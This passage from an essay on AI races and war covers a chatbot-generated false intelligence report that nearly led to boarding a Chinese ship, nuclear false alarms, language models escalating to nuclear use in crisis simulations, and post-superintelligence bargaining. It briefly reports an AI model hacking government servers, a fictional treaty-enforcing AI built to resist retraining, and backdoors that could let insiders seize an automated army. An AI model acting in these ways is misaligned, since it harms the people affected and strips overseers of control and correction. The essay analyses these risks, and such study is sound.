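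The same protection can also frighten a rival that relied on being able to stop the project. MAIM needs both sides to remain vulnerable, and Mueller mentions deliberately leaving AI infrastructure open to attack as one possible way to reassure an opponent, though this means giving up some protection. If China believed that American superintelligence would mean its subjugation, it would see hardened American data centres as the loss of its last defence, and it might attack before they were finished. It would have little reason to fight over the same construction if it expected AI to change the balance of power gradually.

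## War by mistake: haste, false information and crisis decisions

A preventive war begins because a government decides to fight. In an inadvertent war, no government judges war to be in its interest, but mistakes, false information or the two sides' moves in a crisis cause one anyway. For example, a nervous crew might sink a patrol boat they mistook for an attacker, the other navy might retaliate, and the fighting might spread before either government could stop it. The 2003 invasion of Iraq rested on false intelligence, but it was not inadvertent, because American leaders chose it.

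Accurate information could prevent most inadvertent wars if it reached the right people in time. It may do nothing to stop a preventive war, though, because the attacker may be right that its rival is growing stronger.

*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how rapid AI progress might lead to all-out war, draws a similar distinction. Progress might leave no peaceful arrangement that every side wanted to keep, or such an arrangement might exist but leaders might fail to find it because they were under stress and facing problems beyond their expertise. The essay treats this second danger, which it calls "failure to navigate", as easier to reduce, partly by making sure that leaders understand their situation.

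### How haste leads to mistakes

Competition gives armed forces a reason to adopt AI before they have tested it thoroughly, since waiting may leave them facing an enemy that already uses it. Once one side can find and strike targets in minutes, the other has to decide faster too, and may hand more of the work to machines. People also tend to stop checking a system that has given them many good answers, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

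Rendall and colleagues explain why such trust could be misplaced in a crisis. AI improves unevenly, so a system excellent at most tasks may miss something a person would grasp intuitively. They cite Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London and argues that an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Enemies can also manipulate AI systems with carefully chosen inputs. And if hackers have broken into a country's networks, its leaders may enter a confrontation without knowing that their forces are compromised.

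Each government also has to guess what the other's AI can do, because the other keeps that information private. This uncertainty can make bargaining fail and distort how officers interpret a single event. If the radar screens at a base go dark, officers who believe the enemy's AI can blind radars may take it for an attack, though they would once have assumed a fault.

False information can also make people doubt what is true. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August that faster AI analysis made new kinds of mission possible. But he also warned that hostile groups with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). In a crisis, a president might dismiss a genuine video of a rival leader ordering his forces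 to stand down.

Even a very accurate tool will produce mostly false alarms if it searches for something rare. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, and an AI tool flags 99% of those ships and 0.1% of the others. Among 100,000 ships, it will flag about ten that carry the parts and 100 that don't. Ten out of every eleven alarms will be false, although the tool classifies 99.9% of ships correctly. If an analyst goes from checking 1,000 ships a year to screening 100,000 at the same error rate, they will catch more smugglers but also have 100 times as many false alarms to investigate.

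### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated within the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship. An analyst had used a chatbot to produce the report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

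CNN's account relies on four anonymous people familiar with the episode. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly drew on both public information and classified signals intelligence, and it got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to write up the answer as an ordinary intelligence report. This second step may have done as much harm as the first, because the familiar format gave officers less reason to doubt the contents.

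Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces part of CNN's text, in which two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board and two said that military planes were in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report, discovered that AI had helped to generate it and found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but CNN's text credits officials. If a routine check prompted the closer look, the military's safeguards worked, though dangerously late, but if it was one person's hunch, the outcome depended on luck.

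CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that its destination is unknown. The command responsible for American forces in the Middle East did not immediately comment, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released did not independently establish what had happened. The details are specific enough to take seriously, but they come from anonymous sources speaking to one news organisation.

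#### Did the push for AI contribute?

In January, a few months before the incident, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI, promising to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". According to The Jerusalem Post, the strategy was meant to give three million civilian and military staff direct access to leading AI models at all classification levels. Officials told CNN that the United States could not risk falling behind in case it one day had to fight China. Competition with China therefore helped to justify the rapid spread of AI tools, one of which made an error that nearly led to an armed confrontation with a Chinese ship.

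Oversight had not kept up. Schuler reports that different parts of the military used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that in the same month, the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts for that work.

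The timing and weak oversight make it plausible that the strategy contributed, but do not prove it. The analyst might have used a chatbot anyway, as many office workers do, and a war creates pressure for quick answers whatever the policy on AI. An inspector general could learn more by finding out when the analyst's unit got the tool and whether anyone had removed a review that would have caught the error.

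A worse mistake in the same war is a reason not to blame AI too quickly. In late February, an American missile struck a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The senators cited public reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated map data. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, names two central failures that better software might have prevented: a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not share information.

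#### Did it almost start a war?

One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war". Two senior House Democrats wrote in October that the episode "could have easily precipitated a war with China", according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argued that the episode could have led to human extinction.

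Past incidents suggest that a boarding would more probably have caused a diplomatic crisis than a war. In 1993 American officials claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, but inspectors found none of the chemicals, and China protested without using force. In 1999 American planners had the wrong location for a target in Belgrade, and aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy instead, killing three people. That crisis ended with apologies and compensation. Both mistakes happened without AI. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a blog post that cites the Wall Street Journal, describes a more recent boarding, which did not lead to war. American forces reportedly boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean in December 2025, seized Chinese-made components thought to be bound for Iran's missile programme,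 and let the ship go.

The 2026 operation might have been more dangerous, since it would have taken place near a war and concerned nuclear weapons. Even so, war would have followed only if the boarding had gone ahead, Beijing had answered with force, and neither government had backed down. The evidence supports the claim that the report almost caused an armed confrontation, but not that it almost caused a war. The episode was still serious. If each such boarding carried a 1% chance of war, the chance across ten of them would be nearly 10%.

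AI could also cause an incident without any officer acting on its output. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion article, argues that this became a real prospect when an OpenAI model hacked into government servers in Australia, an American ally. If the servers had belonged to the Chinese armed forces, Beijing might have suspected that someone in Washington had ordered the attack.

### Nuclear false alarms

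People have caught more dangerous errors than the one about the ship, sometimes within minutes. The table compares the ship error with three well-known nuclear false alarms.

| Event | False warning | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, November 1979 | A training scenario on a live computer looked like a huge Soviet attack | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| Soviet Union, September 1983 | A satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought five missiles too few for a real attack, and radar did not confirm them |
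| Russia, January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket looked like a possible missile from a submarine | Radar crews saw that it was not heading for Russia |
| United States, spring 2026 | A chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo | Officials examined the intelligence behind the report |

In each case, somebody had evidence or reasoning that did not depend on the faulty system. AI could weaken this protection if one model interprets all the data. If two sensors each give a false alarm on 1% of days and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in 27 years. If a single AI system interprets the data from both, one error can produce both alarms, and they could coincide three or four times a year. An officer would then see two sources agree without realising that both alarms came from the same error.

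Governments also have much less time to check a missile warning than a cargo list. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine arrives sooner. If a government fears that a rival's AI has found its own submarines and launchers, it may not wait even that long to check the warning.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to learn how AI might behave in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early experiment in which models ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The simulations began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and for no obvious reason. Nuclear attacks were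 rare. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. AI companies have long since replaced all these models, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same discussions. The models' responses had much in common with the experts' but could be more aggressive. The models were also poor at representing particular people, since telling a model that all the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made little difference to its choices.

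In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, though the models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

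GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end and far more willing to escalate when it faced a deadline. This result bears most directly on an AI race, because a leader who expects a rival to win within months also faces a deadline. But it comes from one model in a small number of games, and human leaders might react differently.

A simulation like Payne's can reveal a model's tendencies and show how they change when researchers alter one condition, such as the time limit. It cannot give the probability of a real nuclear war. The 95% figure depends on the rules, scenarios and permitted moves. The models faced no real losses, and they may have treated the crisis as fiction. A high rate of nuclear use also does not show that models are more warlike than people, because that comparison would require people to play the same game. Newer models may also behave differently.

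These tendencies could matter even if leaders only ask models for advice, because a model that tends to recommend escalation could influence their decisions. Wilkinson describes a letter in which the House Democrats cited public reports that Trump spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. He reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro.

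### Human control and better warning

Britain, France and the United States committed in 2022 to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China in November 2024. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system, built to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the leadership, and suggest that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. By most accounts, however, the Soviet system still required officers in a bunker to send the final order.

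The pledges also cover only the last step. People made all the decisions about the Chinese ship, so a rule requiring humans to decide would have changed nothing. The senators asked for a stricter safeguard, professional standards that would keep AI-generated errors out of any intelligence report that circulates, especially one that could lead to action against a nuclear-armed country.

AI could also make crises safer. Rendall and colleagues accept that it might give governments better information, help them monitor arms control agreements and be less affected than humans by emotions that distort judgement. It could also give leaders more time to decide. If a president has 15 minutes to respond to a warning, using AI to cut the time needed to check it from ten minutes to one would leave 14 minutes for the decision instead of five. This helps only if governments use the extra minutes to think,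 rather than planning to respond sooner.

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* adds that AI inspectors might be able to confirm particular facts about a rival's weapons without revealing other secrets, and that AI might help governments negotiate agreements they could not otherwise reach. Like the forecasts Kreps hopes for, these tools would help rivals understand each other. But the essay predicts that the danger will increase before the tools are good enough for governments to trust, so it argues for building them early. It also argues that a lasting slowdown in AI progress would help, but warns that a temporary pause could make the period after it more explosive.

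### Small risks over many years

A small yearly risk becomes a large one over a long period. If the chance of nuclear war is p each year, the chance of at least one such war in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of war by mistake is 1% every year, the chance of at least one such war is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century. If the annual chance is 0.1%, the chance over a century is nearly 10%. These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows the true annual chance.

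The formula assumes that the risk stays constant from year to year and that a crisis in one year makes war no more or less likely in the next. Neither assumption is reliable. The Cuban missile crisis led the superpowers to set up a hotline, which probably made later years safer, while a race could make several years in a row more dangerous.

Uncertainty about p also affects the long-run risk. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, but the chance of war over a century is about 47%, compared with 63% if the yearly risk were known to be 1%. It is lower because there is an even chance that the yearly risk is only 0.1%.

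Uncertainty about how AI will affect the risk of war can itself raise the expected risk. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers the possibility that rapid AI progress is as likely to cut the risk tenfold as to raise it tenfold. If the risk starts at 1% a year, it would either fall to 0.1% or rise to 10%. The average of the two is about 5%, five times the original risk, because the increase would add 9 percentage points while the decrease would remove only 0.9.

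The same formula applies to incidents instead of years. If 20 serious false alarms occur each year and each has a one in 2,000 chance of leading to war, the yearly risk is about 1%. If armed forces adopt AI in haste and the number of alarms doubles, the risk rises to about 2%. To bring it back to 1%, better checking would have to halve the chance of any one alarm leading to war.

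## Conflict after superintelligence

The danger of war might continue after a country builds superintelligence. Kunadu's *National Security Is Not International Security* argued that a lead won through hostility could make later conflict worse. Nobody can test this directly because superintelligence does not exist yet, so the evidence on both sides is theory and analogy.

### Kunadu's argument

The argument has four premises:

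1. There may be no sharp line between very capable AI and superintelligence.
2. Without such a line, rivals can catch up with the leader.
3. The leader will then have to coerce them, either to keep its position or to make them follow safety rules.
4. A country that won its lead through hostility will meet more resistance, so the later conflict will be worse.

Kunadu was unsure of the first premise and asked more technical readers to correct him. Even if it is true, smooth progress can leave a rival far behind. Suppose military capability grows steadily and one country is always six months behind another. If capability doubles every two years, the follower has about 84% as much as the leader, but if it doubles every month, the follower has less than 2%. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that if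 growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes proportionally larger over time, even when every country follows the same path.

On the second premise, Kunadu expects a considerable advantage from being first but doubts that it would stop China from catching up in the long run. Much would depend on how cheaply a latecomer could build superintelligence and whether it could hide the facilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe ways in which a leader might make its advantage permanent without attacking anyone. It could buy up rare minerals and the best sites for power stations, build solar farms on the high seas, and use its influence to write international rules in its favour. The largest gains would come from space, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. A rival that built equally good AI a few years later might have far less energy and material to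 use it with.

Kunadu supports the third premise by arguing that military superiority alone does not make other countries follow. American leadership after 1945 also depended on aid, trade, alliances and institutions that others accepted. He fears that a hostile and isolationist race would destroy these, leaving force as Washington's only reliable tool. Even in the 1990s, when the United States had no equal, it could not persuade India and Pakistan to give up nuclear weapons, and both tested them in 1998.

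That example shows a lack of will as much as a lack of power, because Washington never came close to using force against India. A leader that wanted to prevent only one thing, such as unsafe superintelligence, might care enough to succeed, and it could use its enormous new wealth to pay for cooperation. But it would have to keep watching every country that could build such a system, and those countries would have to believe the payments would continue.

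The fourth premise depends on the second, because resentment makes war more likely only if the resentful country can still fight. If the leader's advantage were decisive, past hostility would affect its treatment of the loser more than the chance of war. If rivals caught up or kept a working nuclear deterrent, years of threats would make peace offers harder to believe. Hostility can also fade, as it did when West Germany and Japan became American allies within about ten years of 1945. But that happened only after total defeat and occupation, which no country could impose on a rival that still had nuclear weapons.

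Kunadu makes an exception if there is a sharp line, accepting that it would then clearly be better for the United States to cross it before China. He adds that any sign of such a line would set off an all-out race and leave the winner little time to work through alliances and institutions. The exception may apply more widely than he suggests, because very fast progress could have the same effect as a sharp line.

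### Three cases

Who would have reason to fight depends on how many states have superintelligence and how far apart states are in capability. The cases also differ in whether leaders could reach a peaceful settlement at all. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt uses the term "fundamental instability" for cases where they could not.

#### One state alone has superintelligence

If one state had superintelligence and no rival was close to it, other states would have most reason to attack before the leader used its AI to build weapons and factories, because they would have little hope of winning afterwards. The leader might later use force to stop others from building their own superintelligence or to take away their nuclear weapons. The fight would be over sovereignty, meaning whether other states could still arm themselves and develop technology without the leader's permission.

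Any nuclear weapons that could still reach the leading state would restrain it. Without them, only its own values, laws and politics could. Its promises would not bind it, because nobody could punish it for breaking them, and better diplomacy would not remove this fundamental instability.

Conflict might also move inside the leading state. Dictators now need soldiers and officials, who can abandon them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an automated army could remove this check, and that someone could seize control of it through a hidden back door or instructions an insider had planted. Factions within one country would then have the most reason to fight, and they would be fighting for control of its AI.

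#### Two rivals have it at once

Two states with superintelligence would each worry about losing the ability to retaliate. As MacAskill and Moorhouse explain, a state with truly effective missile defences could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation, so a state that expected its rival to get such defences might strike first. The two might also quarrel over resources that nobody yet owns, especially in space.

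Fear of mutual destruction would restrain both sides. As long as that fear lasted, both would prefer many possible divisions of power and resources to war, so the main danger would be a failure to agree on one. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies catastrophic conflict between advanced AI systems, have given several reasons to doubt that superintelligent advisers would find an agreement.

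In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Torges draws an analogy with the Cuban missile crisis, when both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to it. He argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to reach a settlement, because a dispute can have several reasonable settlements that favour different sides. His simplest example is two people who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If each insists on their own choice, they go alone. Greater intelligence does not determine whose preference should win, and they can also disagree about how to decide, because any rule will favour one of them.

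The ability to make binding commitments can make this worse. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

Whether a side gains by locking in a large demand depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that two sides can each demand either 60% or 40% of a resource. If their demands differ, each gets what it asked for. If both demand 40%, they split the resource equally, and if both demand 60%, they fight and get nothing. A side then does better by locking in 60% if it thinks the chance that its rival has done so is below one in five. If each side would also lose the equivalent of the whole resource in a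 war, the threshold falls to one in 15. More destructive weapons therefore make each side more cautious, but war still follows if both lock in 60% because each wrongly expects the other to give way.

The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that rivals keep their demands but agree in advance on a less destructive outcome if those demands clash. If one side insists on a 50% share and the other on 80%, they might still struggle for control, but without using doomsday weapons. Neither would have to accept the other's idea of a fair share. The centre recognises that a side might demand more if failing to agree would be less destructive, and it is still working out when each side would want to take part.

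Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), also expects timing to matter, because AI systems may become able to start destructive wars before they can inspect each other or design more trustworthy successors. A state that took the time to make its systems easier to inspect might fall behind one that did not.

This work shows how bargaining could fail but not how often it would. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) covers both diplomacy between national AGI projects and negotiations over space. Its model has only two parties, who can fully trust each other's commitments and hide nothing about their strength. It leaves out the choices of developers, who might train the systems to cooperate.

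#### One state has it and its rival is months behind

If one state reaches superintelligence months before its rival, both have a reason to fight soon. The lagging state may want to attack before the leader's advantage becomes decisive, while the leader may want to disarm its rival before the rival catches up. They would be fighting for control of the future. Doubt about the size of the gap would restrain them, as would nuclear weapons that still worked. To avoid a war, the leader could also offer its rival a share of the expected gains.

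Such offers become less generous as the gap becomes clearer. Moorhouse shows why with an example in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Two powers each have an even chance of winning 10,000 units of resources, and the loser is left with 1. Each values every tenfold gain equally, whether from 1 to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Both therefore value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so they should much prefer an even split of 5,000 each.

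Now suppose one of them pulls ahead and has a 99% chance of winning. On the same assumptions, the gamble is worth about 9,100 units to the leader and only about 1.1 units to its rival. The leader will refuse an even split, as it would with any chance of winning above about 92%.

Both sides should still prefer some deal to the gamble, but the commitment problem could undo it. The rival may also reject a tiny share out of pride, and Cotton-Barratt expects pride to become more of an obstacle as rapid change makes people feel unsafe. The best time for a deal is therefore before either side knows who will lead, but a hostile race makes it harder to reach one then.

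### What a race leaves behind

Some effects of a race would outlast it. The table covers whether each would still matter both if one state became dominant and if the rivals stayed close.

| What remains | If one state dominates | If rivals stay close |
|---|---|---|
| Separate supply chains | Could help the loser rebuild, unless the leader controls them | Each side has less to lose from breaking off relations |
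| Secret programmes | Matter until the leader can find them | Each side has to guess what the other is hiding |
| Weapons designed by AI | Matter if anyone else can keep or copy them | Could make a first strike tempting and any war deadlier |
| No tested means of verification | Matters less if the leader can force its way in | Leaves both sides unable to confirm that an agreement is working |
| Mutual grievance | Affects the treatment of the loser more than the chance of war | Makes offers harder to believe |
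| AI systems trained apart | Matter little if only one side's systems have power | Could make bargaining fail |

Separate supply chains may be the first of these to lose importance. If superintelligence can redesign chips and build new factories within a year or two, it will matter less who made the old ones. Until then, a country with its own suppliers is harder to pressure, and outsiders have fewer trade records from which to judge what it is building.

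Weapons would probably matter longest. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. A much larger industrial base could produce much larger nuclear arsenals. They also calculate that enough insect-sized drones to kill everyone on Earth could fit in one large aircraft hangar, so a state might build them quickly and in secret. Even a dominant state that destroyed its rivals' weapons might not be able to destroy every copy of the designs. A small group with the design for an engineered disease could threaten to release it, and the threat would be most believable from people who did not care whether they survived.

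Verification is the easiest of these problems to work on in advance. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a vast secret weapons programme, which the treaty provided no inspectors to look for. Under later nuclear treaties, Washington and Moscow checked compliance with satellites and visits to each other's bases. If the United States and China spend the race hiding their work from each other, they may reach the most dangerous period without having practised similar checks on AI. A superintelligence might invent better methods, but each side would need a reason to trust those invented by its rival's AI.

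The race could also make AI systems worse at bargaining with each other. Torges expects a system to bargain best with others like those it met in training, so two systems that rivals train separately and secretly could have incompatible ideas of a fair deal. He compares them to people from different cultures. In a game where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses, Western students offered 42–48% on average, while average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most experiments that paired people from different cultures found less cooperation, but Torges considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

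Training could even make a system spiteful. Clifton points out that if developers select the systems that score highest relative to their opponents, a system can do well by harming others, even if it also loses something itself. Military competition is an obvious setting for this kind of training. A spiteful system would be more willing to fight, because it would count some of the enemy's losses as gains. Developers could avoid this by rewarding systems for their own results, regardless of how the other side does.

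### Would abundance bring peace?

Superintelligence might make the world so rich that little would be left to fight over. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes, and AI and robot labour could raise them much further, perhaps giving each person thousands of assistants. Leaders who understood this might care more about handling the change well than about getting a slightly larger share. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite evidence that as incomes rise, countries spend more on safety and are less likely to go to war.

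Greater wealth would not reduce the temptation to gamble if states cared mainly about their shares. In Moorhouse's example, an even chance of getting either 99% or 1% of the world's wealth is worth the same as a guaranteed 10%. This holds however wealthy the world is, so growth does not change the gamble's appeal. Abundance reduces the temptation only if extra wealth eventually stops mattering much. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it does, because richer people tend to give up a larger proportion of their wealth to avoid a catastrophic loss.

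Some of what states fight over would stay scarce however rich they became. China's claim to Taiwan is not mainly about income, and only one country at a time can be the most powerful. The First World War began in 1914, when Europe was richer than it had ever been. Cotton-Barratt recommends agreements to share the power that AI brings as well as its material benefits, because many people and institutions want power for its own sake.

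### Agreements that AI could enforce

AI might also remove an old obstacle to peace, which is that no one can enforce an agreement between great powers. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* describes a solution from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which the American and Chinese superintelligences design a new AI called Consensus-1. Its top priority is to enforce their treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it.

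*Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that such an enforcer is plausible. Rivals could jointly train it, inspect its weights and keep them in joint custody, which they could never do with a human official. Leaders would not have to trust it completely, only prefer it to war or to becoming hopelessly weak within months. By then, according to the essay, militaries and economies will be heavily automated, so leaders would already depend on AI for much of what they did.

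In his paper on early agreements, Moorhouse considers four ways to hold a deal together:

- **Balanced growth.** Both sides expand at the same rate, and each punishes small violations before they add up to a decisive advantage. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, and the technology for breaking out might be easy to hide.
- **Staged renegotiation.** The first deal covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and the two sides negotiate again near the end of that period. Whoever is stronger by then can demand better terms, so both may race to get ahead before the talks.
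- **Self-binding systems.** Each side installs AI that will retaliate against violations by the other side, or punish its own government for breaking the deal. The other side then has to confirm that the system really works this way, which may be as hard as watching the government directly.
- **A joint enforcer.** The two sides build an impartial armed force under the control of AI that is bound to uphold the deal. It would have to be strong enough to overpower either of them, so capturing it would be extremely tempting.

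Moorhouse is more hopeful than not, but unsure that such a deal is possible. Both sides would have most to gain from making it early, but the methods for monitoring and enforcing it would then be largely untested. Leaders might also find these methods too strange to rely on.

AI could also help with negotiations. A government often cannot reach a good deal without revealing secrets that would weaken its position. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could share such secrets, negotiate an agreement and then forget everything except its terms. If both sides trusted the arrangement, it would address bargaining failures caused by private information.

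Partial progress could still do harm. Clifton warns that when commitments become somewhat more believable, states may make more threats and have to carry out more of them. A reader of *Freeing Thucydides* argued that as the stakes rise, each side may find the risk of losing unbearable and attack before there is any agreement. On this view, the outcome depends on whether AI improves coordination faster than it increases the temptation to take everything, and no one has a good way to measure either effect.

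### One power or several

A single dominant power could end war between great powers because it would have no rival of similar strength. Several armed superintelligences might fight for a long time, with people as bystanders. *The Polarity Problem* describes humanity as a possible "civilian casualty" of such a conflict, even if many of the systems shared human values. It also identifies an advantage of having several powers, which is that people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do now.

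The world would first have to get through the rise of the dominant power. Kunadu notes that no country has become a global hegemon without conflict since at least 1688. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that an American project to control AI worldwide would need to stay ahead, avoid war, keep control of its own systems, turn them into a decisive advantage and avoid becoming a tyranny. They rate the risks of war and of locking in a bad regime as high. Both ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt to dangerous AI development.

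Concentrated power could last far longer than any past empire. Governments today can lose their supporters, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a government could keep AI supporters loyal indefinitely and that AI could preserve a constitution or ideology unchanged. If the dominant government were cruel or mistaken, nobody outside it could force it to change course. Moorhouse argues that even two systems would be better than one, because people could compare them and they could trade and compete with each other.

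An agreement between several powers could lead to a similar concentration of power. *Freeing Thucydides* expects small agreements to grow into comprehensive ones, until AI enforcers permanently hold all serious military power. The terms would reflect who was powerful when the parties agreed to them. If the negotiating AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than their countries, those leaders could make peace with one another and take everything from everyone else.

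## Treating AI itself as the shared danger

Securitisation need not set rival governments against each other. Leaders could name AI itself as the threat, rather than a rival's progress, and humanity as the thing to protect.

### Threats to more than one state

Macrosecuritisation is securitisation on behalf of humanity or another very large group, rather than one state. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, suggested that it deserved more attention than securitisation theory had given it. The theory had concentrated on states and similar groups, partly because these easily come to see each other as threats, and partly because it is hard to find an audience for a claim about everyone's survival. A defence minister can ask a national parliament for money and powers, but there is no world parliament to grant them on humanity's behalf.

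The very large group that leaders claim to protect may still exclude their enemy. In the Cold War, Western leaders claimed to defend the free world and Soviet leaders the world's workers, each against the other. People can therefore use the language of survival to argue for either a race or an agreement. Someone who believes that superintelligence could destroy everything we value might conclude that democracies must build it first, as Aschenbrenner does, or that nobody should build it until people know how to control it.

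### Why great powers put themselves first

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, called these two responses "national securitisation" and "humanity securitisation". He died in 2023, soon after finishing a doctorate on why states so often fail to protect humanity as a whole. *Nathan Sears*, a colleague's tribute, describes the puzzle Sears started from, which was why the great powers have agreed to act against some threats to humanity, including biological weapons, but not others.

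*Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, reproduces the abstracts in which Sears argued that, since no world body can act for humanity, the response to a common danger depends on whether the great powers agree. He thought their agreement depended on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence domestic groups with an interest in security policy have over the state, and what leaders believe about the threat. When these conditions favour national securitisation, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the common danger. He tested the theory on the control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

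Three cases cannot show which condition matters most, especially because the conditions tend to occur together. When two powers are nearly equal in power, for example, their leaders are more suspicious and their arms makers have more to sell. The theory is still a useful checklist, and all three conditions look unfavourable for AI in late 2026. AI may change the balance of power quickly, AI companies have ready access to the White House, and the American president doubts the danger.

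*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) extends Sears's work with a history of the atomic bomb. Matthew Rendall, who wrote it and also led the paper on the triple risk of an AI race, summarises the argument in a forum post, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's survival. President Truman was only half persuaded that it needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, military plans and alliances depended on the bomb, and getting rid of it had become very hard. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do.

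Rendall's other explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major war rarer but far worse. The risk in any one year may be low, so each generation of leaders can enjoy the benefits and leave most of the danger to later ones. In surveys, many Americans and Russians said that nuclear war might well kill them, but most did not list it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a threat in the distant future that they could do nothing about.

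Rendall believes that deterrence is bound to fail eventually. That would be true if the yearly risk stayed above some fixed level, but not if it kept falling fast enough. With a 1% yearly risk that halved every decade, the chance of nuclear war ever happening would be about 18%. Even then, somebody has to keep reducing the risk.

Rendall sees a possible parallel with AI in an image from the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Companies climb a ladder in the dark and earn five times as much at each rung, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. One more step will always tempt people who care mainly about the near future. Many researchers expect the danger from AI to pass once someone learns to control superintelligence. Rendall doubts this because control may take continual work, and a method that works once may later fail. If so, governments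 would have to maintain any agreement for decades.

### The plan to give up the bomb

The United States once considered handing its nuclear weapons to an international body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this episode for lessons about AI.

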